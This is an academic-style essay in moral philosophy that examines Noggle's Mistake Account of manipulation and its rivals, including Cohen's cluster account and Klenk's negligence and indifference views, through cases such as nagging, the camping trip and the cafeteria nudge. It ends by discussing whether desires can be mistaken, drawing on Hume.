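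In a 2025 book, Noggle words the theory differently and calls it the Mistake Account. According to the book's summary, manipulation is influence that "operates by introducing a mistake into the mental states or processes" of the target. By this definition, the boy's influence must work through a mistake, as it does on the short drive but not when the father has a migraine. The boy doesn't have to aim at a mistake. Noggle defends the theory again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), forthcoming in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

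The word "processes" is useful because some people make a mistake without acquiring a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Cohen gives an example from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A person with five pages to copy is more likely to get to the front of the line by giving a reason, such as being in a rush. But asking to go first "because I have to make some copies" worked just as well. Everyone in the line has to make copies, so this is no reason to let someone go first. The people in the line believe nothing false about the person asking, but they mistakenly respond to an empty phrase as if it were a reason.

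The 2025 definition is also about the influence, whereas the 1996 definition was about the person exerting it. In 1996, Noggle took acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion and defined it by the actor's intention. His encyclopedia entry treats definitions based on something about the manipulator as an alternative to the Mistake Account. This suggests that an influence can be manipulative even if nobody meant to lead anyone astray. Whether the person exerting it acted manipulatively would then be a separate question, and the answer could still depend on intentions. If Noggle took this route, he could say that a sincere racist's speech is a manipulative influence and still deny that the racist is doing what a cynical manipulator does. The one-sentence definition does not settle how the two questions are related.

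It also leaves open whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. People often make mistakes that nobody notices, which suggests an objective standard. So does a phrase Cohen quotes from the 2020 paper, where Noggle calls the target's akratic response to an incentive "disproportionate to its actual magnitude". The word "actual" suggests that the manipulator's opinion doesn't matter. But akrasia is a conflict with the target's own judgment, so that part of the theory looks target-relative. And in 2024, Werner still described Noggle as holding that the relevant norms are those the influencer endorses.

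Noggle could combine an objective standard for faulty mental states with the target's own standard for akrasia. The drawback is that tricked and pressured people would then be mistaken in quite different senses. Othello is mistaken because Desdemona is faithful, whatever he thinks, whereas the father is mistaken because he does what he himself thinks is worse. Calling both cases mistakes is more informative than joining trickery and pressure with an "or", but it doesn't remove the difference between them.

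There are practical reasons to stop relying on the manipulator's standard. In his 2021 article on politics, Noggle pointed out that dozens of people may work on a campaign advertisement, and some may think it gives voters good reasons while others think the reasons are bad. It isn't clear whether the advertisement counts as manipulative when all of them think the reasons are bad, when a majority do, or when whoever makes the final decision does. He considered this a serious problem for theories of political manipulation, though perhaps not for theories that guide our judgments of individuals. Judging the advertisement by what it does to viewers would avoid the problem. According to the encyclopedia, Noggle also thinks he can state the Mistake Account in terms of tracking reasons, although that raises the familiar question of which reasons count.

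Some critics think that defining manipulation by the mistake covers too much. In one of Cohen's examples, Smith wakes up grumpy, and a passerby asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but he says he has no clue to avoid a conversation, and the passerby walks on. Smith has influenced the man by giving him a false belief. Cohen thinks this is a lie but not manipulation, because Smith gives no thought to how the man's mind works and isn't using him in any scheme. That seems to match how people talk, but Noggle could reply that "manipulation" sounds odd here only because "lie" is more exact, just as it would be odd to introduce one's poodle as a mammal.

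### The camping trip

Cohen's main objection is that people can give in to manipulative pressure without making any mistake. He illustrates this with a case from Anne Barnhill. Two parents are discussing a family camping trip. One wants to go and the other doesn't. The keen parent calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent then judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them.

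Suppose the reluctant parent preferred staying at home by 3 points, and disappointing the children would take 5 points off that option. Going is now the better option by 2 points, so agreeing to it isn't akratic. It isn't the result of trickery either, because the reluctant parent knows exactly what has just happened. But the keen parent's tactic looks like a clear case of manipulation.

Noggle could answer that this is situational manipulation, like Smith's treatment of the admitting officer at the clinic, because the keen parent has changed the circumstances so that it is now rational for the reluctant parent to agree. In his 2021 article, Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option without removing any of the others, whereas a trap closes off options that were open. Once the children have cheered,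 the reluctant parent can no longer stay at home without disappointing them. Cohen says that we can treat the case as "indirect" manipulation, so he and Noggle could agree about what happened and disagree about whether a single theory has to cover it.

The problem with this answer is that anything that makes refusing worse for the target also changes the target's circumstances. Once the boy starts nagging, his father can no longer have both a quiet drive and a son with an appetite for dinner. If the father gives in because of his migraine, the nagging works like a trap and is situational manipulation. If he gives in akratically, against his better judgment, it is psychological manipulation. People call it manipulation in both cases, usually without asking how the father decided, so one word covers two different things. Noggle set out to solve this puzzle.

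In another of Cohen's cases, the target even ends up with the better option. A woman can't decide between two options. Her friend knows that she always has trouble with final decisions and that one option is plainly better by her own standards. Worried that this option will soon be gone, the friend rushes and prods her until she is anxious and irritated and shouts that she'll take it. Cohen says that the friend bypassed the woman's reason by pressuring her, although the woman made no mistake and didn't act akratically.

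Noggle has more replies available here. If the woman's anxiety went beyond what the deadline warranted, it was a faulty emotion, and he can count the prodding as manipulation without mentioning akrasia. If the deadline was real and some anxiety was fitting, he can deny that the friend manipulated her. In 1996 he used the term "non-rational counselling" for attempts to move people, by means other than argument, toward the attitudes they ought to have. He added that we can still criticize such a counselor for being pushy, which seems a fair description of the friend. Cohen has since written a commentary on the Mistake Account for the debate that De Marco and Davies organized.

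### The cook and the lodger

Klenk directed two further cases of pressure at Noggle's 1996 theory, and complained that "pressure" itself still needed an analysis. Akrasia provides one, but it doesn't obviously fit his examples.

In the first example, Carola's husband, Mark, is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly. At lunch he tells her to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. Keeping him safe matters more than avoiding a bad lunch, so Carola isn't akratic if she eats it. If Mark is bluffing and she believes him, he has deceived her, which the theory can easily explain. If he means it, hardly any reasonable person would refuse, and Noggle could say that Mark is coercing her, just as people generally think of ordinary blackmail as coercion. But Carola could also make a mistake. She may think that eating the lunch will only encourage more threats, and that she ought to leave it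 and get help. If she eats it anyway because she can't bear the scene, she acts against her own judgment.

The other example, Taylor, is a harder case for Noggle. Taylor drinks with the fraternity only to keep his cheap room. Suppose he saves a few hundred dollars a month by staying and thinks this is worth some unpleasant evenings. Then he isn't akratic, so if this is manipulation, it doesn't work by akrasia. Nor is anyone coercing him, because he could pay more and live elsewhere.

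It isn't clear that this is manipulation, though. Klenk doesn't mention anyone who is trying to get Taylor to drink. If the house required its lodgers to help with the cleaning, and Taylor hated cleaning, most people would call this a condition of living there. The case becomes more like manipulation if we add that the other residents tease Taylor whenever he puts down his glass, and he keeps drinking although he has decided that the room isn't worth it. But then he is acting akratically, as Noggle's theory requires. Taylor may also be wrong to think he would lose the room, and if the others encourage that belief, they are tricking him. The example is therefore a weaker objection to the theory than the camping trip, where one parent is clearly trying to influence the other.

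### Where coercion begins

The camping trip, the migraine and the lodger who prefers to stay all raise the same problem for the step from "not coercion" to "too small to make giving in the better option". That step works only if every consequence bad enough to make giving in rational is coercive, and many are not. Suppose someone very slightly prefers to have the last biscuit, and a friend says he will be a little annoyed if she takes it. She sensibly leaves it for him, but he clearly has not coerced her.

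The usual threshold for coercion is higher, at the point where any reasonable person would give in. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, use this threshold to distinguish coercion from manipulative pressure. The burden of refusing can then fall into three ranges. If it is less than *g*, only an akratic person would give in. If it is so great that nobody could reasonably refuse, the pressure is coercive. If it lies between the two, this particular person has good reason to give in, but nobody is coercing her. Noggle's argument from akrasia covers only the first range.

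He could say that pressure in the middle range isn't manipulation, or is manipulation only in the situational sense. That is easy to accept about the biscuit, but harder to accept about the doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, who will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient agrees partly because agreeing seems likely to improve their relationship, and someone who depends on a doctor's goodwill may be right to care about that. If so, one of the original examples of manipulative pressure falls in the middle range.

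Still, akrasia separates manipulation from coercion better than the amount of pressure does. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes with a rich man who offers a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist than the threat, but only the threat is coercion. So manipulation can't simply be pressure that is weaker than coercion. Cohen says that people regard the rich man's offer as manipulative, but Noggle's argument implies that it is an ordinary offer, because a million dollars is worth more than a pair of shoes. Noggle's view seems at least as plausible. In another of Cohen's examples, a girl tells a teenager who has a crush on her that she'll think he's really cool if he does something. Her words may move him more than the risk of arrest would. If he does it while knowing that her good opinion isn't worth it, Noggle can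 call this manipulation, however strong the pressure was.

Cohen also argues that the kind of incentive matters as well as its size. Withdrawing encouragement from someone may have as strong a psychological effect as withdrawing their welfare support, but people are more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive. Noggle has a good answer, which is that two losses can feel equally bad without being equally important. Someone who gives in to keep the money for food and rent is probably acting sensibly, whereas someone who gives in to keep a parent's praise may be giving up far more than the praise is worth.

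That answer isn't available in Cohen's other comparison, between a monetary incentive and a sexual one, because he stipulates that the two are equally strong both in fact and in the target's eyes. In many settings only the sexual incentive would seem manipulative. Suppose a man wants a colleague to swap shifts with him, and she thinks she shouldn't. He might offer her fifty dollars or flirt with her. If she would give in akratically to either, the theory gives the same verdict on both. Noggle could accept this. If the man knows she doesn't think fifty dollars is enough, and waves the notes in front of her hoping she will weaken, he is tempting her, and Noggle has counted temptation as manipulation since 1996. But if he simply makes the offer and she happens to weaken, it seems harsh to call him a manipulator.

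### When giving in is wise

Even if pressure often works through akrasia, it doesn't follow that an akratic choice is always a mistake. Cohen doubts that people always make a mistake when they give in to social pressure against the balance of reasons. We all live under constant pressure from one another, and he thinks it is a virtue to be willing to give way at the right moments. A person with this virtue has some doubt about her own judgment. She understands that other people may see things they can't explain at the moment, and she has a sense of when to trust them. She gives way because she has learned how to live with other people, and Cohen stresses that she isn't calculating how much energy it would take to resist.

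A defender of the Mistake Account can accept most of this. If the woman trusts her friends' judgment more than her own, then going along with them may be what she thinks best, and she isn't akratic. If she still thinks it best to refuse, her willingness to give way is a good trait that has led her wrong this time. Trusting people is also generally a good trait, but a trusting person who hands her savings to a swindler has still made a mistake.

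Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, raises a deeper doubt by arguing that akrasia isn't necessarily irrational. He argues that many of us have somewhat different beliefs, desires and preferences in different situations, so a person can do what she thinks is best for a part of herself while knowing that it isn't best for her as a whole. On his view, this meets all the criteria for akrasia but may still be rational. For example, a student may think that she ought to stay in and study, all things considered, but let her friends nag her into going dancing. She may be more playful and less worried about the future when she is with them, and she may go for the sake of that side of herself. Her friends have got her to act akratically, but if Sebo is right, she may not have made a mistake.

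Noggle writes in the encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people, and he cites Cohen's objections. He could allow for Sebo's cases by saying that pressure is manipulative only when the akratic choice is also irrational. But then we would have to decide how much weight the student ought to give to the side of her that likes dancing, as well as whether she acted against her own judgment.

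## The case against an objective standard

The Mistake Account does not specify whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. In 1996, Noggle chose the manipulator's own standard. He gave two arguments for this choice and raised a doubt about the objective alternative, and anyone who prefers an objective standard must answer all three.

### Lies that turn out to be true

Suppose a hotel clerk wants a traveler to take a room, so he tells her that there are no more trains that night. He believes there is one in an hour, but the railway has just cancelled it. The traveler now believes something true, but the clerk has still lied, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Noggle thinks that acting manipulatively depends on the influencer's beliefs in the same way. He thinks lying and manipulating are the same thing when the tactic is a plain assertion that the speaker disbelieves.

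By an objective standard, someone could tell a sneaky lie to get another person to do something and yet not manipulate them, because what they said happened to be true. Someone could also manipulate another person by saying what they believed to be both true and relevant. Noggle finds both results counterintuitive. He adds that if the manipulator's beliefs set the standard for deception, symmetry suggests that they should also set it for influence on desires and emotions.

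The comparison with lying is a good one, but we could also compare manipulation with misleading. The hotel clerk lied to the traveler without misleading her about the trains, while an honest clerk with an old timetable might mislead her without lying. Manipulation could divide in the same way. In the picnic story, whether Paul acts manipulatively would depend on what he believes, and whether Peter is manipulated would depend on whether Paul's influence really left him with a fault. Noggle leaves room for this, because he says he is defining acting manipulatively as opposed to being manipulated.

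He could reply that being manipulated is more like being lied to than like being misled. Nobody is lied to unless somebody lies, and the same is presumably true of manipulation. But if Iago's hints had left Othello unmoved, we would say only that Iago had tried to manipulate him, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. So "manipulate" implies success in a way that "lie" doesn't, and an objective test could be a test of success. Similarly, a man who stirs sugar into his uncle's tea, thinking it is arsenic, has tried to poison his uncle and failed.

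One of Noggle's own examples is a problem for this reply. Two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who tends to brood about work at the table, which annoys the third person. The rival mentions a new finding in the chemist's field, knowing that the chemist will start brooding. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but Noggle says the rival acts manipulatively, because she thinks the finding is irrelevant to what the chemist should be paying attention to.

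Now suppose the finding shows that an experiment the chemist left running is about to catch fire. The rival has made him think about the laboratory, as he should. By an objective standard, she tried to manipulate him and failed, like the man who tried to poison his uncle with sugar. But the uncle is unharmed, whereas the rival's plan worked. The chemist broods, and she has the third person to herself. Many people would say she manipulated him, even though she did him a favor.

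### Rules that people can follow

Noggle's second argument is that it makes little sense to prohibit people from doing something if they can't tell when they are doing it. People often don't know what someone else's ideals are, or what is true or appropriate, but they do know what they themselves think the other person ought to believe or feel. If the definition of manipulation refers only to that, the influencer can always tell whether they are breaking a rule against it.

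People can break many rules without knowing it. A driver with a faulty speedometer may exceed the limit, and a cook may serve spoiled fish that smelled fine. These rules still guide people, who can get the speedometer checked and buy fish from a reliable shop, and we usually go easier on those who took care. A rule against leaving people with worse beliefs and feelings could work the same way. Noggle might answer that manipulation is a more personal charge than speeding, and that it would be unfair to bring it against someone who meant well and took every care. But that objection is about the seriousness of the accusation, and it would apply even if people could easily find out which emotions are appropriate.

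People also probably don't always know their own intentions. In *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that develops Noggle's theory, Dunstan (2023) accepts that people can act on an intention without being fully aware of it. A husband may realize only afterwards that he mentioned an old debt to make his wife feel too guilty to argue. If so, people can unknowingly break the manipulator-relative rule too. The rule may even reward self-deception, because a salesman who talks himself into believing his own pitch no longer breaks it.

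Dunstan has a fair reply to the opposite complaint, that outsiders can never know what a manipulator intends. If a man says he loves all races equally but votes for openly racist candidates and avoids people of other races, we don't have to believe him. We can likewise infer what a manipulator thinks from evidence such as how much he stands to gain.

Finally, Noggle argues that nobody may be able to formulate objective norms. He notes that artificial intelligence researchers have long struggled to define relevance, and he doubts that any objective standard for appropriate emotion exists. He writes that waiting for someone to come up with one "does not seem promising". Klenk, who rejects Noggle's theory on other grounds, calls his arguments against objective norms powerful.

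But we can often tell whether something is relevant without having a formula for relevance, as judges do every day. The manipulator-relative standard also depends on these notions more than it may seem to. When Paul thinks that anger would be unfair to Mary, he thinks he is right. If no emotion is ever really appropriate or inappropriate, then Paul is confused, and it is hard to see why moving Peter away from a confused man's ideal should count as leading Peter astray. Noggle could say that Paul's belief is a psychological fact, whatever it is about, and that this is enough to show that Paul is being devious. That seems true, but then the theory is about deviousness, and we can no longer use it to determine whether anything has gone wrong with Peter.

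### What the manipulator must care about

Werner likes that Noggle's original definition is simple, that it avoids long-running disputes about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality, and that its comparison of manipulation to lying could explain why manipulation is wrong, other things being equal. But Werner thinks Noggle leaves unclear how far influencers must try to take on the other person's role, and argues that the theory needs an "identification requirement" to be plausible and determinate.

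Suppose a father makes his daughter ashamed of wanting to study music rather than medicine. He sincerely thinks she ought to feel ashamed, but he has never tried to imagine what music means to her. He isn't manipulating her by the original definition, but his sincerity wouldn't excuse him under a requirement like Werner's, because he formed his idea of how she should feel without considering her.

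Seeing things from the other person's side corrects only some errors, though. The sincere racist can imagine himself as one of his listeners and conclude that he would want to be warned, because his error is about the group he fears, not the people he is talking to. To count him as a manipulator, we would have to require him to take care over his evidence as well as sympathize with his audience. Under that standard of reasonable care, people who never checked their evidence would count as manipulators, but Paul would not in the version where Mary's usually reliable sister misinforms him.

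Some people who influence others are odd rather than careless. Dunstan imagines a man called Casanova, who thinks that the purpose of life is to have as many romances as possible, and that the ideal beliefs are whichever ones will attract the person one is pursuing. He is a Marxist with one partner and a traditionalist with the next. When a friend falls for a devout woman, Casanova tries to get him to believe in her religion, although he doesn't believe in it himself. By his own ideals, Casanova is improving his friend's beliefs, so by the manipulator-relative standard he isn't manipulating his friend.

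Dunstan proposes that the norms are objective but that the influencer's beliefs determine how they apply. Everyone ought to believe what is true, attend to what is relevant and feel what is appropriate, and Casanova can't replace these norms with his own. But what counts as true, relevant or appropriate in a particular case depends on what the influencer thinks. Casanova is manipulating his friend because he doesn't think the doctrines are true. The sincere racist believes what he says, so he still isn't manipulating anyone.

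This works well for beliefs but much less well for emotions. The norm that people should feel what is appropriate has very little content until someone specifies which feelings are appropriate. A husband might think his wife should feel ashamed whenever she disagrees with him. He accepts Dunstan's norm and merely has a terrible view of how it applies, so on this account he can shame her every day without manipulating her.

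Dunstan does show that there are fewer sincere cases than we might think. Jason Hanna describes a cult leader who honestly believes that his recruiting tactics help people see the truth. Dunstan replies that such tactics often include "love bombing", in which members shower newcomers with affection they know is exaggerated. A leader who uses this tactic is therefore trying to give recruits at least one belief he knows to be false, however sincere he is about his doctrine.

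### The target's own ideals

A target-relative standard avoids the problem of Casanova, because only the target's ideals matter, not the influencer's strange ones. It also fits the common complaint that manipulators get people to betray their own values.

Gorin describes a case where it works well. Ms. Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening, because she thinks nothing that might improve her health is futile. Her doctor, Rasmussin, thinks the treatment would be wasted on her and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. She decides against it, though by her own ideals she should have insisted on it.

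Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks manipulators who believe there are good reasons for the behavior they bring about. Rasmussin, for example, thinks Ms. Jackson should go without the treatment because she is dying and other patients need it more. But Noggle's norms apply to mental states, not behavior. Rasmussin fixes her attention on a one in ten risk. If he considers that risk irrelevant, he is manipulating her by his own standard as well as by hers.

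The weak point of the target-relative standard is that people's own ideals can be badly wrong. Jacques acted on his own ideals when he killed himself after losing his faith, so by this standard his cousin James didn't manipulate him.

In a stranger example from Klenk, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden. Klenk stipulates that there is ample evidence for doing so, but all the sources Bart trusts favor Trump. Bart loves donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should be in office, so Kelly appeals to that belief. Kelly also thinks that a belief is justified only if it fits the believer's evidence, so by his own standard he has given Bart an unjustified belief. By Bart's standard, donkeys are an excellent reason to vote for Biden. By an objective standard, Bart's conclusion is well supported, but he reached it by attending to something irrelevant.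 Klenk isn't sure whether Kelly has manipulated Bart.

The target-relative standard faces its worst cases when the manipulator is responsible for the target's ideals. Suppose a mother brings up her daughter to believe that a good daughter never refuses her mother anything. Years later, when the daughter wants to spend a holiday elsewhere, the mother's guilt trips make her feel exactly as guilty as she thinks she should. The more successful the upbringing, the less the guilt trips count as manipulation under the target-relative standard.

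A defender could say that the ideals that matter are those people would accept if they reflected calmly and knew all the relevant facts. The daughter might then give up her rule. But we can't apply that test without deciding which facts are relevant and which influences distort reflection. Noggle hoped to avoid such questions by rejecting the objective standard.

### Good arguments, fitting anger and salad

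All three standards assume that manipulators produce, or try to produce, some fault in the target. Several philosophers doubt this. In one of Gorin's examples, a candidate named Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular positions on everything else, and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these positions are also correct. The people who vote for her platform have good reasons for doing so and act on them. Once elected, she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively, because she picked her positions for their popularity alone.

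A mistake theorist can point out that Green's voters didn't know that emissions were the whole point of her candidacy. In Klenk's simpler case, a politician who doesn't care about the environment at all finds that voters do, gives good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk considers the reply that her voters violated a norm against acting on insincere influence. He objects that this is nearly circular, because manipulation would then be getting people to violate a norm against being manipulated.

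The mistake theorist doesn't need a special norm, though. The voters presumably believe that the politician cares about the environment. This belief is false and relevant to whether she will keep her promises. Suppose she had told them, "I don't care about any of this, but the arguments are good and you seem to like them." If they had voted for her anyway, it would be odd to say she had manipulated them. Her arguments and motives are the same in both versions, so the false belief seems to make the difference.

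In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents. Their public anger dismays his base and undecided voters, which helps his cause. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist comments, so it isn't clear what mistake his opponents have made. They may have failed to see that their protests would help him. But if they do see this and protest anyway because they think silence would be worse, they have made no mistake, and the mistake theorist has to say that the politician trapped rather than tricked them. As with the camping trip, this reply keeps the theory consistent by excluding some of what people call manipulation.

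The cafeteria nudge divides philosophers even more. A manager puts the salad at eye level because he knows more people will then choose it. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation, although the manager isn't trying to make anyone's mental states worse. Noggle, whom Cohen quotes, agrees that it is manipulation but thinks it involves a mistake, because the position of the salad has nothing to do with whether to eat it. Cohen replies that taking what is in front of you isn't substandard. People can't examine everything, and it can be rational to save a few minutes of a short lunch break by settling for something good enough.

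Cohen presents this as a dilemma for Noggle. If taking the nearest salad is a mistake, the norms must be very demanding. But under such demanding norms, an interviewer who is impressed by a good suit also makes a mistake, and hardly anyone thinks that wearing a suit to an interview is manipulation. If the norms are relaxed enough that the interviewer makes no mistake, taking the nearest salad doesn't seem to be a mistake either. The mistake theorist's best option is probably to accept this and say that the nudge isn't manipulation unless it draws more attention to the salad than the salad deserves, a result that defenders of nudges would welcome.

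Cohen's shrewd beggar is a harder case. The beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but he wouldn't have stopped in the street. Now his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look frivolous next to the beggar's need. He gives, and in doing so he acts on his own values. Noggle could call this non-rational counselling, since the beggar has made the father notice something that deserves his attention. But the beggar chose the moment because he knew the father would find it hard to refuse, and someone in the father's position might well feel used.

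### Klenk's negligence account

Klenk concludes that we should look at how manipulators choose their methods instead of looking for faults in their targets. Manipulation, on this account, is negligent influence. An influencer who isn't negligent meets two conditions:

1. If a method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. The method the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the target.

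A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what the reasons support, and to do it because they recognize those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a show of emotion that helps someone see what matters.

The insincere politician fails the first condition, because she would have used bad arguments if they had worked better. The manager would have used any arrangement that sold salad. Sulkers and naggers just want to get their way. The account therefore covers pressure as well as trickery, and people who manipulate without realizing it. Klenk compares manipulators to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitters, people who don't care whether what they say is true.

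Under Klenk's formal definition, violating either of the two conditions is enough for manipulation, but elsewhere he describes manipulators as violating both. If either is enough, a well-meaning teacher with a confusing diagram is a manipulator, because the diagram doesn't reveal any reasons. If both are necessary, the insincere politician isn't a manipulator, because her good arguments do reveal reasons. Klenk's later version of the theory, the indifference view, avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the purpose of revealing reasons explains the choice of method.

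Klenk's account still covers a great deal, including wearing a suit to an interview or smiling at a clerk, which people usually do because it works. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often harmless. Lovers manipulate each other, and parents manipulate small children, though they owe the children more reasons as the children grow up. This position is consistent, but it doesn't distinguish the suit from the guilt trip, as most theories of manipulation are meant to. The account also seems to miss what is worst about Iago. He certainly doesn't care whether his hints help Othello see his own reasons, but he also wants Othello to believe something false.

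Dunstan shows how a defender of Noggle's original theory could borrow Klenk's insight. A busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup, which contains butter, is vegan. He neither knows nor cares whether it is. He didn't set out to deceive her, but Dunstan thinks he manipulated her recklessly. Dunstan therefore counts any intentional influence as manipulative unless the influencer intends the target not to fall short of the ideals. This covers the insincere politician too, since she has no such intention. But it also covers someone who asks a stranger to pass the salt, who has no such intention either. The definition would be more plausible if it required carelessness about a real risk that the target will fall short of the ideals.

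### Cohen's cluster account

Cohen thinks these difficulties arise because manipulation has no defining norm. Influence can have bad outcomes without being manipulative. In one of his examples, two people on a hopeless date fill the silence by explaining abstract ideas to each other, and each comes away with a few badly supported beliefs. Neither has manipulated the other, because both were just keeping the conversation going. Someone can also manipulate by a good method, such as presenting a valid proof when he knows his listener won't be able to follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so.

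Small details can also matter in ways that a definition is unlikely to anticipate. Suppose David wants Dina to come to a party because she might bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina asks David whether she should go and he truthfully says that she would meet useful people there. But Cohen thinks David is manipulating her if he offers the same advice without being asked, knowing that she is attracted to him.

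Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept and lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. They include the kind and intensity of the intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, and the effect on the target. Others are whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, whether the target becomes a pawn in a larger plan, and whether people would ordinarily expect such influence. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. We perceive which combinations amount to manipulation rather than working it out from a rule.

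Iago meets nearly all of these criteria. The interview suit meets few, and it seems innocent partly because interviewers expect candidates to dress up. The cafeteria nudge falls in between, which fits the disagreement about it. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, also argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are too interwoven for us to define manipulation by contrasting them.

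A mistake theorist can agree that people use the word in this way and still want a definition. Noggle anticipated this in 1996, saying that readers who didn't share his sense of "manipulation" could treat it as a technical term or take him to be recommending a way of using the word. He said the usefulness of that recommendation would depend partly on whether it drew attention to morally important features. The mistake theorist can also say that several of Cohen's criteria are common signs that someone is inducing a mistake, since people who exploit weaknesses and hide what they are doing usually have a reason to. But using someone as a pawn isn't a sign of a mistake, and it seems to be what is objectionable about the shrewd beggar.

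Relying on perception is also least helpful when people disagree. The racist's supporters see an honest warning where his critics see manipulation. Cohen expects some disagreement and doesn't think a theory should remove all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the middle position that even a theory without strict criteria should give some guidance about particular cases.

The table below shows whether six cases count as manipulation under each of the three standards and under Klenk's later view. It leaves out Cohen's account, which places cases on a scale instead of classifying each as manipulation or not.

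| Is this manipulation? | Objective standard | Manipulator-relative standard | Target-relative standard | Klenk's indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere racist frightens his audience | Yes | No | Yes, if his listeners want to fear only real dangers | No, if he chose his methods to help them see the danger |
| The rival distracts the chemist with news that turns out to be urgent | No, only an attempt | Yes | No, if the chemist thinks such news always deserves attention | Yes |
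| Casanova talks his friend into false beliefs that will make him attractive | Yes | No, unless we adopt Dunstan's amendment | Yes, if the friend wants his beliefs to be true | Yes |
| James argues Jacques out of his faith | Yes, if Jacques's despair is unfitting | Yes, if James thinks it is unfitting | No | Yes |
| A politician who doesn't care about the environment argues well for protecting it | Yes, if she wins votes through the false belief that she cares | Yes, if she is relying on that belief | Yes, if she wins votes through that belief and her voters want the truth about her | Yes |
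| A manager puts the salad at eye level | Only if the salad gets more attention than it deserves | Only if the manager thinks it does | Only if it does by the customers' own ideals | Yes |

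## Whether desires can be mistaken

Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful is mistaken because it is false. It is much less clear what could make a desire mistaken. A man who wants a silk shirt isn't claiming to have one, so the fact that he doesn't have one doesn't show that his desire is mistaken. Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to get people to change it.

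People still accuse manipulators of tampering with desires. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with "a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". If advertisers manipulate consumers this way, a theory of manipulation based on norms for mental states has to identify something wrong with wanting the shirts. It also has to identify something wrong with B. F. Skinner's wanting to lecture from the hallway, as his students supposedly conditioned him to do.

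### Hume's argument

The best-known argument that desires can't be mistaken comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Something can be contrary to truth or reason only if it represents things as being a certain way and gets them wrong.
2. Passions, which for Hume include desires and emotions, don't represent anything. A man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does.
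3. So a passion can't in itself be contrary to reason.

On Hume's view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Hume allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it isn't. Hume added that, strictly speaking, even then the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

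This leaves an objective standard with little basis for calling desires mistaken. An advertiser who falsely convinces a man that silk shirts will get him promoted has given him a faulty belief, which the norms for belief already cover. If conditioning makes someone want something without changing what he believes, on Hume's view nothing in his mind is faulty.

Hume's position also threatens the argument from akrasia. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The father does this when he buys the ice cream while thinking it better to refuse, and Noggle's argument requires this to be a mistake. For Hume, one desire has proved stronger than another, and he compares this to a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it is placed.

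Hume could still criticize the father. He thought that some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people confuse them with reason, and that strength of mind means letting the calm passions prevail over the violent ones. The father lacks strength of mind, which is a weakness, not an error. A Humean could therefore say that the boy manipulates his father by exploiting a weakness. This view is close to Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, and accepting it means giving up the idea that trickery and pressure both work through mistakes.

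### Coherent desires

Even if no single desire is mistaken, a person's desires may not fit with one another or with the rest of what she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural norms, which require a person's attitudes to cohere, from substantive norms, which require them to respond to reasons. Someone violates a structural norm if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if she intends to go to medical school and believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, but doesn't intend to take it. A man who wants to bet his life savings on a horse may have entirely coherent attitudes, even though there are strong reasons against the bet.

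The two differ in what we need to know to apply them. Anyone can see that the would-be medical student is incoherent without knowing whether she would make a good doctor, but to judge whether she should want to be one, we need to know a good deal about her and about medicine.

In Noggle's 1996 paper, the norm for desires is that they should match the person's own judgment about reasons. Noggle called desires that meet this norm "subjectively rational". By this test, the norm is structural, because we can tell whether Skinner's desire violates it by comparing the desire with what Skinner thinks he has reason to do. We don't need to know whether lecturing from a hallway is a good idea.

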